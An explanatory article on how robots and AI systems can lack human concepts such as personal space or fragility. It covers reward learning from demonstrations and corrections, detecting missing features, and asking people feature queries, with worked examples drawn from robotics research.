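# Teaching an AI system a concept it lacks, and checking what it learned

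## What it means for an AI system to lack a concept

People who use an AI system often care about things that the system cannot take into account, because its designers did not think of them or because nothing in its training data depended on them. Researchers in robotics and machine learning study how to find these missing concepts, how to teach them without asking a person for thousands of labels, and how to check that the system learned the intended concept rather than something that happened to accompany it in the teaching examples.

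A robot arm can move as its program tells it to without personal space or fragility having any influence on the movement. For example, an arm might carry a mug of coffee to a kitchen table along the shortest path, which passes a hand's breadth in front of a seated person's face and makes the person flinch. Later, the same arm might take a wine glass out of the dishwasher, grip it as hard as it gripped the mug, and snap the stem.

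A concept is a distinction that a person draws and can apply to new cases. Someone who has the concept of fragility can look at an unfamiliar vase and judge whether it needs care. A robot's software instead uses features, which are functions that take in a situation and return a number for how strongly some property is present, such as how near the gripper is to the table. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, write a feature as φ(s), where s is the state of the scene (joint angles, object positions) and φ is high where the property is strong and near zero where it is absent. The system's representation is its full set of features, whether an engineer wrote them or a network learned them, and a property that doesn't change the value of any feature cannot affect what the system does.

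The reward function links features to behaviour by giving each possible behaviour a score, which the system tries to maximise. The score is often a weighted sum of features, added up along the path. Suppose the arm scores a path by its length in metres and its closeness to the person, with weights −1 and −2. The direct path is 1.0 m long with closeness 0.8, so it scores −1.0 − 1.6 = −2.6. A detour behind the chair is 1.4 m long with closeness 0.1, so it scores −1.4 − 0.2 = −1.6, and the arm takes the detour. Without the closeness feature, the scores are −1.0 and −1.4, and the arm goes back to passing in front of the person's face. Changing the weight on length does not help, because a heavier penalty still favours the direct path and a positive weight would make the arm take needlessly long paths around the kitchen.

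The teacher, the person who has the concept and tries to convey it, also has to watch for proxies, which are features that agree with the concept on the teaching examples but depart from it elsewhere. If the concept is "fragile", the proxy "made of glass" separates wine glasses from saucepans but fails on an egg and on a thick glass casserole dish. For personal space, the obvious proxy is distance to the body. *SRL Proxemics* (2026), a work on wearable robotic limbs, cites earlier findings that people's comfort also depends on the direction of approach, the robot's behaviour and the person's prior experience. *Beyond the Plane* (2025) adds height, because closeness to the face or head causes more discomfort. It uses the pressure a body part can bear as a stand-in for how sensitive that part is. Edward T. Hall's classic account of personal space, with its intimate, personal, social and public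 zones, can obscure these other factors by making personal space look like a matter of distance alone. To rule out a proxy, the teacher needs examples on which it and the concept disagree.

### Learning a reward from a person

Engineers rarely know the right weights in advance, so the system has to learn them from the person. In imitation learning, the system copies what the person did in each situation, including any mistakes. In reward learning, it uses the person's behaviour as evidence about the reward function behind that behaviour, and this function can also apply in kitchens where nobody gave a demonstration.

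Bobu and colleagues use a standard model of a person who chooses well most of the time. The probability that the person demonstrates a path τ grows exponentially with its reward:

P(τ) = e^R(τ) / Σ e^R(τ′)

The sum runs over all the paths τ′ that the person could have taken. The program learns by adjusting the weights to make the demonstrations as probable as possible. When the reward is a weighted sum, at each step the program subtracts the average feature totals that the current weights predict from the totals of the demonstrated path, then shifts each weight by a fraction of the difference. A real arm has endless possible paths, so in practice the program estimates that average from a sample.

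In the kitchen example, suppose the weights start at −1 on length and 0 on closeness, and the only options are the direct path and the detour. The model gives the detour a probability of 0.40, so it predicts an average closeness of 0.52 and an average length of 1.16 m. The person then demonstrates the detour, which has closeness 0.1 and length 1.4 m. The weight on closeness changes by −0.42 times the step size, as the person wanted, but the weight on length also changes, by +0.24 times the step size. The update therefore treats the detour partly as evidence that the person likes long paths. Bobu and colleagues describe the same problem when a person steers a cup away from a laptop. That single demonstration is equally consistent with the person wanting the cup upright or just liking curved movements. More demonstrations in more varied scenes would resolve the ambiguity, but they would take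 more of the person's time.

Comparisons are another source of evidence. People are bad at putting exact numbers on a property ("this glass has fragility 0.7") but can usually say which of two things has more of it. The Bradley–Terry rule, which R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952, connects such answers to a feature:

P(s over s′) = e^φ(s) / (e^φ(s) + e^φ(s′))

Here P is the probability that the person ranks s above s′. If the wine glass has the value 2 and the mug has the value 1, the probability that the person calls the wine glass more fragile is e² / (e² + e¹) = 7.39 / 10.11, or 0.73. Equal values give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. The probability depends only on the difference, so values of 12 and 11 also give 0.73, and comparisons alone cannot determine where the scale begins. Training changes φ until the answers that people gave become probable under the rule.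 The rule has the same form as the model of demonstrations when there are only two paths to choose from.

### Four ways to lack a concept

An arm that mishandles a wine glass may be short of quite different things, and a remedy for one can be useless for another.

The sensors may carry no information about the property. A camera across the kitchen will not pick up a hairline crack in the stem, and teaching from its images cannot make up for that. *TouchBench* (Zeng, Kou and colleagues, 2026) isolates this case. Five people wore a head camera and a pressure-sensing glove while handling everyday objects, which produced 900 clips. The researchers then put questions about the clips to four vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in text. One question was which of two bottles holds more liquid, and it was worded the same whether the bottle was transparent or opaque. The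 models averaged 66.4% on comparisons where the property was visible to the camera and 49.8% where it was not, with guessing at 50%. The gap was wider on the tasks that came in both versions, 66.4% against 45.9%, so it was not just a result of the hidden-property questions being harder.

The remedy is to add another sensor. When Zeng and colleagues added a text summary of the glove readings to the prompt, accuracy on the hidden properties rose to 62.9%, and the touch summary without any video raised it to 68.7%. However, further training on video alone also raised one model's accuracy to 67.4%, even though the video supposedly hid these properties. The researchers suspect that the model learned to use visual correlates, such as the thickness of a stretched bundle of rubber bands when asked how many bands there were. Teaching a system about something its sensors cannot register may therefore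 appear to succeed because the system has learned a proxy.

In other cases the system receives the information but has no feature that computes the property. For example, the arm's camera captures the seated person, but the representation contains only path length and the tilt of the mug. An engineer can write code for the missing feature, or the teacher can supply data from which a network learns it, such as feature traces, which are sequences of states along which the feature steadily decreases. *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* (Bobu and Peng, 2022) distinguishes a missing feature from one that the robot learned badly. A badly learned feature needs more data, and teaching a new one from scratch would waste the person's effort. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) adds that a representation can also track irrelevant things, or track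 the right thing at the wrong level of abstraction, such as distance to laptops when the person meant all electronics.

A feature is underspecified when the system has it but the teacher's input has not settled how much it matters. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe a person who demonstrates how to carry a coffee cup past a laptop. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and avoiding collisions, so the distance to the laptop varies between demonstrations. The robot has a feature for that distance, but the demonstrations fit equally well whether the person does not care about the laptop or does care and was busy with the cup. Merker and colleagues multiply each feature's weight by a second number for how much attention the person paid to that feature. When attention is near zero, every possible weight explains the demonstrations equally well,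 so more demonstrations given with the same inattention would not help. The remedy is to tell the person which feature is in doubt and ask for demonstrations with that feature in mind. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* proposes a similar division of labour, in which language conveys which features matter and demonstrations convey how much.

Finally, a system may be able to compute the distinction but have no word or other signal that points to it. Suppose the person wants special care for "glasses that survive being held but not being put down hard". A language model might well separate those glasses from the rest in its internal activity, but no short English expression reliably picks out exactly that distinction. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) treats this as a communication problem. Humans and machines each have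 concepts the other lacks, and even the concepts they seem to share probably differ on close inspection. The paper proposes adding a new word, or neologism, to the model's vocabulary and using training to tie it to the concept. In a proof of concept, new words trained this way controlled the length and variety of a language model's responses. *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm* (2021) had proposed a similar idea, imagining a system that finds an item missing from its vocabulary of symbols and works with the human to learn it.

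### Having the word without the concept

In 2026, every large model can use the word "fragile" correctly. Xu (2026), in *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle*, checked this with GPT-4.1, by then an old model. Xu had it compare household objects by name, two at a time and in both orders, and turned the answers into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry rule. Its judgements of which object was more fragile matched human labels with an accuracy of 0.81, which is respectable given that the human labels needed only 70% agreement among annotators to count.

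A robot arm that handles fragile objects needs more than the word "fragile". Many arms now run on a vision-language-action model, which is a vision-language model further trained on robot recordings to output motor commands. Xu examined seven of these with probes, small classifiers that predict a property from a network's internal activity. Using the activity on the object's name, the probes could pick the more fragile of two objects, but their accuracy was only 0.19 above chance, which ranked fragility tenth of twelve properties. The figure was 0.10 higher in the vision-language models from which the seven were built, so training on physical interaction had made fragility harder to read from that activity.

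Xu then tested whether a physical property affects the movement, using mass rather than fragility. In simulation, Xu increased the mass of a milk carton from 32 to 309 grams and changed the instruction to call it full. Most of the policies lifted it as before, within the ordinary variation between runs. One policy lifted it more slowly, but it slowed just as much when the instruction called the carton empty, so the slowdown came from the new wording rather than the weight.

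Kachaev, Moskalenko and colleagues (2026), in *Does VLA Even Know the Basics?*, found a similar break with a different method. Their robot arms answered questions by placing a cube on one of two pictures, which took almost no motor skill. On most topics beyond colour and shape, the robot models scored about as well as chance, while the vision-language models they were built from scored some 20 to 40 points higher. That gap is approximate, because the original models answered a differently worded question in text. More tellingly, probes could often read the correct answer from the robot models' middle layers, but did worse towards the layers that produce the action. One model, Magma, still did well on most topics; its training had mixed robot data with ordinary image-and-text tasks.

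These robots represent the distinction faintly, but it is lost before it can affect their movements. This is mostly a case of unsettled importance. Xu suggests a plausible cause. Recordings of people steering robots show whether a task succeeded but not whether the robot handled the object with care, and one way of moving is good enough for nearly everything in them. If that is right, the robot needs lessons in which the property changes the movement required. More explicit instructions are unlikely to be enough. In *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense*, Guru, Argus and colleagues (2026) asked robot policies to pick up objects that should be held by a particular part, such as a hot pan by its handle. Even with very specific prompts, the robots chose the correct part only about half the time.

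A general model also lacks the individual user's version of a concept. Bobu and Peng give the example of two coffee drinkers, one who wants the cup quickly whatever the mess and one who would rather wait than have anything spill. Personal space varies at least as much. According to *SensHRPS* (2025), the distance people prefer to keep from a robot depends on its size, direction of movement and social role, and taller or more human-like robots often need to stay further away. A model that can list Hall's four zones of personal space still has no number for how close a given robot arm may come to a given person's face when it is carrying something hot.

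### Scoring how well two representations agree

Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, use "representational alignment" for the degree to which the internal representations of two systems agree, a quantity that psychologists and neuroscientists were measuring long before roboticists took it up. For robots, Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, propose this score:

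ψ(φ_R, φ_H) = −min_F Σ_s ‖Fᵀφ_R(o_R) − φ_H(o_H)‖² − λ · dim(Φ_R)

The symbol φ_R stands for the robot's representation and φ_H for the human's. The robot and the human observe the same situation s through different senses, so their observations are written separately as o_R and o_H. F is a linear map, a table of numbers used to estimate each of the human's features as a weighted sum of the robot's. The first term sums the squared errors of the best such map over all situations. The second subtracts a penalty, λ, for every feature in the robot's representation. A perfect match would score zero if λ were zero.

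The formula combines four requirements, and a small example shows what each one does. In the example, the human's representation has two features, closeness to the face and fragility of the load, each either 0 or 1. This gives four situations: mug far away (0, 0), mug near the face (1, 0), wine glass far away (0, 1) and wine glass near the face (1, 1). The example compares four robots, with λ set to 0.1.

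| The robot's features | Squared error | Size | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| closeness | 1.50 | 1 | −1.60 |
| closeness, fragility | 0 | 2 | −0.20 |
| closeness, fragility, tablecloth colour | 0 | 3 | −0.30 |
| closeness, "exactly one of closeness and fragility" | 1.33 | 2 | −1.53 |

The representation should capture everything relevant and leave out what is irrelevant. A robot that represents only closeness has to estimate fragility, and its best estimate, half the closeness value, gives a squared error of 1.50. Including tablecloth colour adds a penalty of only 0.1 here, but it can do harm in a real lesson. If the red cloth was on the table whenever the person demonstrated a detour, the robot may assign some of the weight to the colour red.

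The third requirement is that the human's features should be recoverable with little time and effort. The last robot in the table has all the information. Anyone who knows the closeness value and whether exactly one of the two properties holds can work out the fragility. But that takes a rule with an exception, which a weighted sum can't express. Bobu and colleagues restrict F to linear maps because a more complicated translation would need many more labelled examples from the person. The remaining requirement, that people can understand the representation, has no term of its own in the formula. Meeting it takes almost no extra work once the translation works, because the robot can then show the person situations labelled "close to the face, not fragile" and the person can object.

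A few groups have measured something close to the error term. In one comparison that Bobu and colleagues review, features that a person had taught one at a time had a third of the error of raw observations, but the advantage disappeared when the taught features were noisy. Muttenthaler and colleagues report that most of the vision models in one set of tests agreed poorly with human judgements of similarity, and that a learned linear map could close much of the gap. This suggests that those models already represented much of what people attend to, but gave it the wrong weights. Muttenthaler and colleagues also caution that better alignment does not always bring better performance or more human-like behaviour, which fits the case of the robots in which the distinction was lost before it reached the motors.

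Nobody can compute the score exactly, because the human's representation can't be inspected and the sum runs over every possible situation. Bobu and colleagues say they have no practical way to solve the problem they pose. In practice the score has to be estimated from a sample of situations, and the result depends heavily on which ones are chosen. Suppose the person tests the four robots only on the mug far away and the wine glass near the face. Closeness and fragility always agree in those two situations, so the robot that has only closeness recovers both features without error. It scores −0.10, a better score than that of the robot that has both features.

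## Finding out that a concept is missing

When a person pushes a robot arm away from their face, an ordinary learning rule adjusts the weights on the features the arm already has. It always finds an adjustment, because some set of weights fits the push less badly than the others. In an example from *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018), the arm has no feature for distance to the person, but the push also lowers the arm a little, so the program increases the weight on staying near the table. From then on the arm travels lower, which the person never asked for. Keeping track of uncertainty about the weights doesn't prevent this mistake, because the program still only compares the available explanations with one another. To notice that a concept is missing, it has to check whether any of them fits the push well.

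### Comparing a push with the easiest push

Bobu and colleagues propose a check that assumes people don't waste effort. Someone who wants the arm lower will push it roughly straight down, because pushing sideways as well is tiring and achieves nothing. If a push took far more effort than the change in the known features required, the person was probably trying to change something other than those features.

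To turn this into a number, the program adds a quantity β to the model of a person who chooses well most of the time. β multiplies the reward, so a person with β = 0 chooses at random and a person with a very large β almost always chooses the best option. The program works out how the push u would change the arm's path and what feature values the new path would have. It then searches for u*, the smallest push that would have produced the same feature values. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, write the resulting estimate as:

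β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here ‖u‖² is the squared size of the push, λ is how much the person minds effort, and k is the number of independent directions a push can take, which is seven for an arm with seven joints. The formula gives the β that makes the observed push most probable. If D is the difference in brackets, the logarithm of that probability is −βλD + (k/2) ln β, plus terms without β. It peaks where k/(2β) = λD, and solving for β gives the formula. The researchers call β̂ the robot's confidence that its features can explain what the person did.

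For example, suppose the arm's only feature is height above the table. To keep the arithmetic short, treat pushes as forces in three directions, so k = 3, and set λ to 0.5. One person wants the mug lower and presses down with 10 newtons, accidentally pushing sideways with 1 newton. Another wants the mug away from their face and pushes sideways with 10 newtons, while leaning on the arm with a downward force of 3 newtons.

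| What the person wants | Sideways | Down | ‖u‖² | ‖u*‖² | Difference | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mug nearer the table | 1 | 10 | 101 | 100 | 1 | 3.00 |
| mug away from the face | 10 | 3 | 109 | 9 | 100 | 0.03 |

Only the downward part of a push changes the height, so the smallest equivalent push is the downward part alone. With a threshold of 0.5, the program learns from the first push and raises an alarm at the second. Without the check, the second push would have changed the weight on height three-tenths as much as the first did, even though the second person did not care about height.

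In Bobu and colleagues' 2022 work on learned features, the robot asks the person to teach it a new feature when its confidence falls below such a threshold. The person teaches the feature with ordered examples. The program adds it with a weight of zero, then uses the push that triggered the request to set the weight. The researchers assume that the person can say what they were trying to correct, which is reasonable just after a deliberate push.

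The threshold has no natural value. Doubling every weight and halving β leaves all the predictions unchanged, so the program has to fix the overall size of the weights before it can compare confidences. Even then, the confidences depend on λ. The researchers therefore calibrated the threshold on pushes whose purpose they knew. Twelve people each corrected a robot arm that was carrying a cup, changing its distance from the table, its distance from the person or the tilt of the cup. The researchers then recalculated the confidence as if the robot had only some of these features, so the same push could be explained in one calculation and unexplained in another. They did this separately for each feature, because people often disturb several features by accident. Unexplained pushes gave confidences close to zero. Explained pushes gave higher confidences on average (p = 0.0017), but these varied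 widely because some people pushed more skilfully than others. A threshold that catches nearly every missing feature will therefore probably also catch some clumsy pushes meant to change features the robot already has.

For their user study, Bobu and colleagues scaled each update by the probability that the robot's features explained the push, instead of using a hard cut-off. Another twelve people corrected the arm's height or the tilt of its cup, and in half of the tasks the arm had no feature for what they were correcting. In those tasks, the arm ended up closer to the desired path than with the ordinary rule (p = 0.001). In the other tasks, the two rules did equally well. Participants also reported less unintended learning, but they didn't feel that the robot understood them or did the task any better. This makes sense, because ignoring a push prevents damage without teaching the robot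 anything.

### Applying the test to whole demonstrations

When the person guides the arm through the entire task, the program has no small push to compare, so it tries many combinations of weights and β and calculates how probable each makes the demonstration. It raises the alarm if, for every set of weights, the best-fitting β is below the threshold.

In the earlier kitchen example, the arm's only feature is path length, and the person demonstrates the 1.4 m detour when a direct path of 1.0 m was available. With a weight of −1 on length, the probability of the detour is 1 / (1 + e^(0.4β)). This is 0.40 at β = 1 and 0.018 at β = 10, so the best fit is the lowest β the program can choose, and the person appears to have chosen at random. This result depends on which weights the program considers. If it can also try +1, a preference for long paths, then β = 10 gives the detour a probability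 of 0.98. The program then gets no sign that a concept is missing, and the robot learns to prefer long paths.

Bobu and colleagues tried the test on demonstrations from twelve people, who moved a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf to just above a table with a laptop on it. The robot had three features: efficiency of movement, distance to the table and distance to the laptop. The program considered 19 sets of weights and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100. When people were trying to protect the laptop, ten of the twelve demonstrations gave high confidence in the correct weights. When they were trying to keep the coffee away from their own bodies, for which the robot had no feature, confidence was low for every set of weights, and combining all twelve demonstrations lowered it further.

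Two other cases went less well. When the person was in a different position, some of the paths that avoided their body also stayed well clear of the laptop, and the program reported high confidence that the person was protecting the laptop. Other people in the same set-up took a short path past the laptop, and their demonstrations did produce the low confidence that signals a missing concept. With all twelve combined, confidence stayed low, although the program still rated the laptop explanation slightly more likely than the others.

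The opposite error occurred with a feature the robot had. The distance-to-table feature summed the distance along the whole path, so the best path dropped straight to the table and then skimmed along it. Most people lowered the cup gradually because that felt natural. A single demonstration of this kind looked like noisy behaviour, and the program could not clearly identify the table as the reason until it had processed all twelve demonstrations.

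### Reading neglect from variation

Low confidence is a sign that something is missing, but it doesn't identify what. Merker and colleagues instead consider a robot that has a list of features and needs to find out which ones the teacher neglected. Their method, Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying, uses the fact that people keep a feature steady when they attend to it. Someone who is careful about the height of the mug will carry it at about the same height every time, while its distance from a bystander may vary widely.

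The program calculates the variance of each feature over the n demonstrations:

σ² = Σ (φ(τ) − φ̄)² / (n − 1)

φ(τ) is the feature's total along the demonstrated path τ, and φ̄ is the mean of these totals. Averages along the path do equally well if every path has the same number of points. Suppose that in five demonstrations the mug's average height above the table is 10, 12, 11, 9 and 13 cm, and its average distance from a seated person's face is 20, 60, 30, 70 and 40 cm. The variances are 2.5 and 430 cm².

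These numbers can't be compared directly, because distance to a face may vary more than height even when the teacher attends to both. Merker and colleagues therefore simulate the variances to expect. For every subset of the features, they generate 20 demonstrations from an artificial teacher who attends to those features and ignores the others. They repeatedly draw ten of the 20 and record each feature's variance. This gives two reference distributions for each feature, one for when the teacher attends to it and one for when the teacher doesn't.

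The program then scores every hypothesis about which features the teacher neglected. Suppose the observed variance in distance has a likelihood of 0.40 if the teacher neglected distance and 0.05 if they attended to it. The observed variance in height has a likelihood of 0.02 if they neglected height and 0.30 if they attended to it. The score for "only distance neglected" is 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.12. The scores for "neither", "both" and "only height" are 0.015, 0.008 and 0.001. If all four hypotheses were equally plausible beforehand, the probability that the teacher neglected only distance is 0.12 / 0.144, or 0.83. Multiplying the likelihoods assumes that the variances are independent given which features the teacher attended to.

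Two features give four hypotheses, but eight give 256, and many of the features may have nothing to do with the task. For example, the distance from the mug to an apple on the table will vary widely because nobody cares about it. To remove such features, the researchers described the task to a language model, GPT-5.2, and asked about one feature at a time. They told it to keep a feature only if ignoring it would commonly lead to an outcome that a typical person would consider clearly bad, and to drop the feature when in doubt. This saves the teacher from pointless questions, but it can also remove a feature that matters to someone with an unusual preference. Someone who wants hot coffee kept away from a bowl of chocolates would probably never be asked about the bowl.

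The robot then names the neglected feature in a fixed sentence that begins "I am uncertain how to handle" and asks for new demonstrations that focus on it. When it relearns the weights, it gives the old demonstrations a low attention value and the new ones a high value for the neglected feature, and does the reverse for all other features. The new demonstrations therefore determine the weight on distance from the face, and the old ones determine the weight on height. This matters because the person may be careless about height when giving the new demonstrations.

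In simulation, a robot arm carried a coffee cup past a laptop and a person, a task with four relevant features. The artificial teacher gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two features, then up to five more on request. With one feature neglected, the method did better than asking about randomly chosen features and nearly as well as a version that was told the right answer. The advantage remained when the researchers added four irrelevant objects and switched on the filter. However, the artificial teacher behaved exactly as the method assumes, either ignoring a feature completely or attending to it reliably. Neglect also did not always matter. When the teacher ignored height, the learned reward was already good at the start, because paths that did well on the other three features tended to stay near the table anyway.

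### What the spoken explanation changed for people

Merker and colleagues then tested the request on twelve people with a real Franka arm. Everyone heard the four aims at the start: keep the mug upright, near the table, away from the laptop and away from people. Each person taught the robot under three conditions, in varying order. In one, the robot only asked for demonstrations. In another, it first performed the task as it currently understood it. In the third, it named the feature it was uncertain about, which was distance to the person in one task and distance to the laptop in the other. An experimenter read the requests aloud, and people gave three demonstrations per task. The request in the third condition always named the correct feature, so the study measured the value of a correct diagnosis but did not test the detector meant to produce it.

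The researchers measured how much the new demonstrations improved the paths the robot would choose, as a fraction of the range from the worst possible path to the best. After an explanation, the paths improved by 0.021 on average. In the other two conditions they became slightly worse, by 0.018 after a plain request and 0.016 after the robot's own attempt. The differences were statistically reliable, but a gain of about 2% of the range is small for three extra demonstrations.

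Most of the gain came from the weighting. When the researchers relearned the reward from the same explained demonstrations but weighted old and new ones equally, the result (−0.017) was no better than without an explanation. When they applied the weighting to all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. In practice the robot could not have applied it in the other two conditions, because it would not have known what people were concentrating on. The explanation therefore helped mainly by enabling the robot to interpret the demonstrations, and it is less clear that it improved the demonstrations themselves.

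People followed the instruction. After an explanation, nearly all of them said they had emphasised the named feature, whereas after watching the robot's attempt they often picked the wrong one. They also became less consistent about the features the robot had not mentioned. But their average distance from the named object hardly changed, because they understood the request in two ways. Some took "distance to the laptop" to mean a safe working distance and moved closer than before, while others stayed as far away as they could. In the task about distance to the person, the spread between participants was more than four times as large as after a plain request. If a robot learns from a whole household, several people who all attend to a feature but want different things could produce the same high variance as one person who neglects it.

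Explanations did not make teaching feel easier. Participants rated their workload similarly in all three conditions. Five preferred the explanation, five preferred the robot's own attempt, and two preferred the plain request.

### Noise, indifference and coincidence

Both methods infer what a person had in mind from how they moved, but the same movement can have several causes. A push that wastes effort may come from someone who cares about a concept the robot lacks or from someone with an awkward grip. Bobu and colleagues add that their method cannot distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people behave. It also does not distinguish a missing feature from a badly learned one, so the robot may ask for the wrong kind of lesson. More input helps with clumsiness, because random errors tend to cancel out, but Bobu and Peng point out that a robot correcting itself in real time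 may have only a few pushes to learn from. They suggest better models of human error.

Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying has difficulty with indifference, because distances are scattered both when people don't care about a feature and when they neglect it. The method deals with this by asking people, and the language model removes some features that hardly anyone would care about. But the request tells people to focus on the feature, so even an indifferent person has to do something with the laptop, and the weighted relearning would treat whatever they do as a considered preference. Merker and colleagues propose that a future version first ask whether the feature matters at all.

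Wrongly concluding that a teacher neglected a feature can also do harm. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, reuse the diagnosis to choose questions about which of two paths a person prefers. When the diagnosis flags a feature that the teacher had demonstrated well, the program discards what it had learned about that feature. In their simulations, the robot then started out worse than with a correct diagnosis and needed several answers to recover.

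Coincidence is harder to deal with because it triggers no warning. The variance in a distance can be low even when the teacher isn't attending to it. If the seated person is always at the far end of the table, the mug's distance from them barely changes, and the program may infer that the teacher was attending to that distance. The same happens if the laptop is right beside the person, because keeping the mug a steady distance from one also keeps it a steady distance from the other.

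When a person corrects a robot by pushing it, a proxy for the missing concept can explain the push perfectly. Suppose a robot arm has a feature for speed but none for fragility, and the person holds it back as it puts down a wine glass. Pushing against the movement is the easiest way to slow the arm, so the formula gives high confidence and the robot learns to move slowly. Later it puts down a saucepan just as slowly, and the person hurries it along. This push is also the easiest way to change the speed, so confidence is high again and the robot learns to move faster, which puts the next glass at risk. The formula is applied to one push at a time, so it would miss the contradiction. Testing one set of weights against all the demonstrations would reveal it, because no single weight on speed fits both slow glasses and fast saucepans.

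Such coincidences are more likely in richer systems, because the more explanations a system has, the more likely one of them fits any given input. Bobu and colleagues call this a fundamental problem. A large neural network can usually find something that fits a single push. Some researchers therefore train several networks on the same data and treat disagreement between them as a sign that the representation doesn't cover the new input, but networks that have all learned the same proxy will agree. Varied input that separates the proxy from the concept is a more dependable remedy. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) offers a low-effort way to get such input, in which the person moves an object while the robot's motion stays the same, so only the moved object can explain the correction.

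Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying can also find neglected features only among those the robot already has, because it calculates a variance for each feature on a list of candidates written by an engineer or suggested by a language model. If the distance from the mug to the person's face is not on the list, the robot cannot ask about it, however much that distance varies. The confidence test needs no such list, but when it indicates that something is missing, the person still has to work out what it is.

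## Asking people about features

A robot that finds or suspects a gap in its representation can ask the person about it. Researchers call these questions feature queries, but the questions have very different effects. Suppose a robot arm carries kitchen utensils past a seated person. After the person chooses between two paths, the arm could ask which feature mattered most. It could also show two paths and ask which is better, telling the person to concentrate on the distance to their face. Or it could show a knife at one distance from the face and a spoon at another, and ask in which case the arm keeps its distance better.

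Answers about importance, or about which path is better, only change the weights on features the arm already has. The answer about the knife and the spoon can change the distance feature itself, so that 40 cm counts as plenty for a spoon but too little for a knife. Only this question can teach the arm a new distinction, and even then the arm needs an existing feature to build on.

### Asking which feature matters

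*Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2012) compares three kinds of query a robot can make while it learns a skill. In a label query, the robot performs the movement and asks whether it was right. In a demonstration query, the robot puts its hand in a chosen starting position and asks the person to show it the movement from there. In a feature query, the robot asks about one aspect of the task, such as whether it can pour from different heights.

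People who are learning a task mostly ask about features. Cakmak and Thomaz showed twelve people two videos of each of four simple tasks, such as moving a yellow block up and down over a bin as if salting food, and let them question the experimenter. Of their questions, 82% were about features, 14% were about whether an action was right, and 4% were requests for a demonstration. In more than half of the feature questions, participants gestured or moved an object. One participant gripped the block in several ways while asking whether the grip mattered, which made the question clear without naming the grips. A robot can ask this way too, but only about features on its list, whereas these participants thought up features as they went along.

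Cakmak and Thomaz then had a humanoid robot, Simon, ask 18 people two prepared questions of each type while they taught it to pour cereal, salt a salad and pour a soft drink. Thirteen ranked the feature queries as the smartest. Participants disagreed about which type gave Simon the most information, and the study could not settle this because Simon did not learn from the answers. Fifteen of the 18 answered the feature queries with a plain yes or no, but one participant could not do so when asked about pouring from different heights, because the answer depended on the situation.

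Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, turned the question about importance into evidence for a reward-learning program. Their program shows a person two paths, asks which one they prefer, and then asks which feature was most responsible for the preference. In the version that the researchers fitted to people's answers, the probability that the person names feature f is:

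P(f) = e^(β|w_f d_f|) / Σ e^(β|w_i d_i|)

Here w_f is the weight the person puts on the feature, d_f is the difference between the two paths in that feature, and β measures how reliably people pick the right feature. The sum runs over all the features. People are therefore likely to name a feature if they care about it and the two paths differ in it. The program multiplies its belief in each set of weights by the probability of both answers under those weights, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

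In the earlier kitchen example, the person prefers the 1.4 m detour with closeness 0.1 to the 1.0 m direct path with closeness 0.8. Two sets of weights could explain this. The first is −1 on length and −2 on closeness, and the second, which describes a liking for long paths, is +2.5 on length and 0 on closeness. Both put the detour ahead by 1.0 and give the person's choice a probability of 0.73, so we cannot tell from the choice which is right. Then the person names closeness as the reason. Under the first set, closeness changes the difference by 1.4 and length changes it by 0.4, so with β = 1 this answer has a probability of 0.73. Under the second, closeness changes it by 0 and length by 1.0, so the probability is 0.27. If both sets were equally plausible before the answer, the first now has a probability of 0.73.

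The program also chooses which pair of paths to show, picking the pair whose answer is expected to remove the most belief from wrong weights. Under the formula that Basu and colleagues use, this is the pair whose answer is hardest for the program to predict. This rule is sensible when the uncertainty is about the weights, but an answer can also be hard to predict because the person would be guessing.

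In simulations with seven driving features, such as speed and distance to other cars, the program got closer to the true weights with feature answers than with the same number of plain comparisons. Ten students with driving experience answered 20 questions of each kind, and the program learned one driving style from each set. The students then compared both styles in ten new traffic scenes and chose the one learned with feature questions 74% of the time.

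Part of the benefit may come from easier comparisons. In a pilot study, the estimated reliability of people's comparisons between paths was β = 5.65 with feature questions and 1.6 without them. For two paths whose rewards differ by 0.5, this increase in reliability raises the chance of picking the better one from 0.69 to 0.94. Basu and colleagues point out that their program tends to pick pairs that differ in only a few features, which makes them easier to judge.

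The program also learned faster when simulated people could skip feature questions they were unsure about. But when it took likely skips into account in choosing its questions, it learned about as slowly as it did without any feature questions. This surprised the researchers, who blame the rule for selecting questions.

The features a person does not mention can also be informative. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) ask people to describe what mattered in a choice and treat everything else as irrelevant. Suppose someone prefers the detour and says only that it stays away from their face. The program creates a second comparison in which the two paths swap lengths, and assumes the person would still choose the one further from their face. If the options differ in five unmentioned features, a single answer yields 31 extra comparisons, one for each combination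 of features the program can swap (2⁵ − 1).

This multiplies the data, but it can go wrong when a feature mattered to the person but was outweighed by others. For example, a person may dislike long paths but accept a detour anyway and not think to mention its length. Together, the original comparison and the invented one then push the weight on length towards zero.

Peng and colleagues tested the method on mushrooms with six features, such as colour and smell. It needed fewer comparisons than a program given only people's preferences between mushrooms, and the advantage was greatest when just one feature mattered. The result held with answers from real people, although they applied a scoring rule the researchers gave them rather than their own tastes. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, 2026) also uses stated reasons to keep a program from rewarding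 features that merely accompanied the preferred option. The learned rewards were up to 1.5 times as accurate as those of competing methods in situations unlike the training ones.

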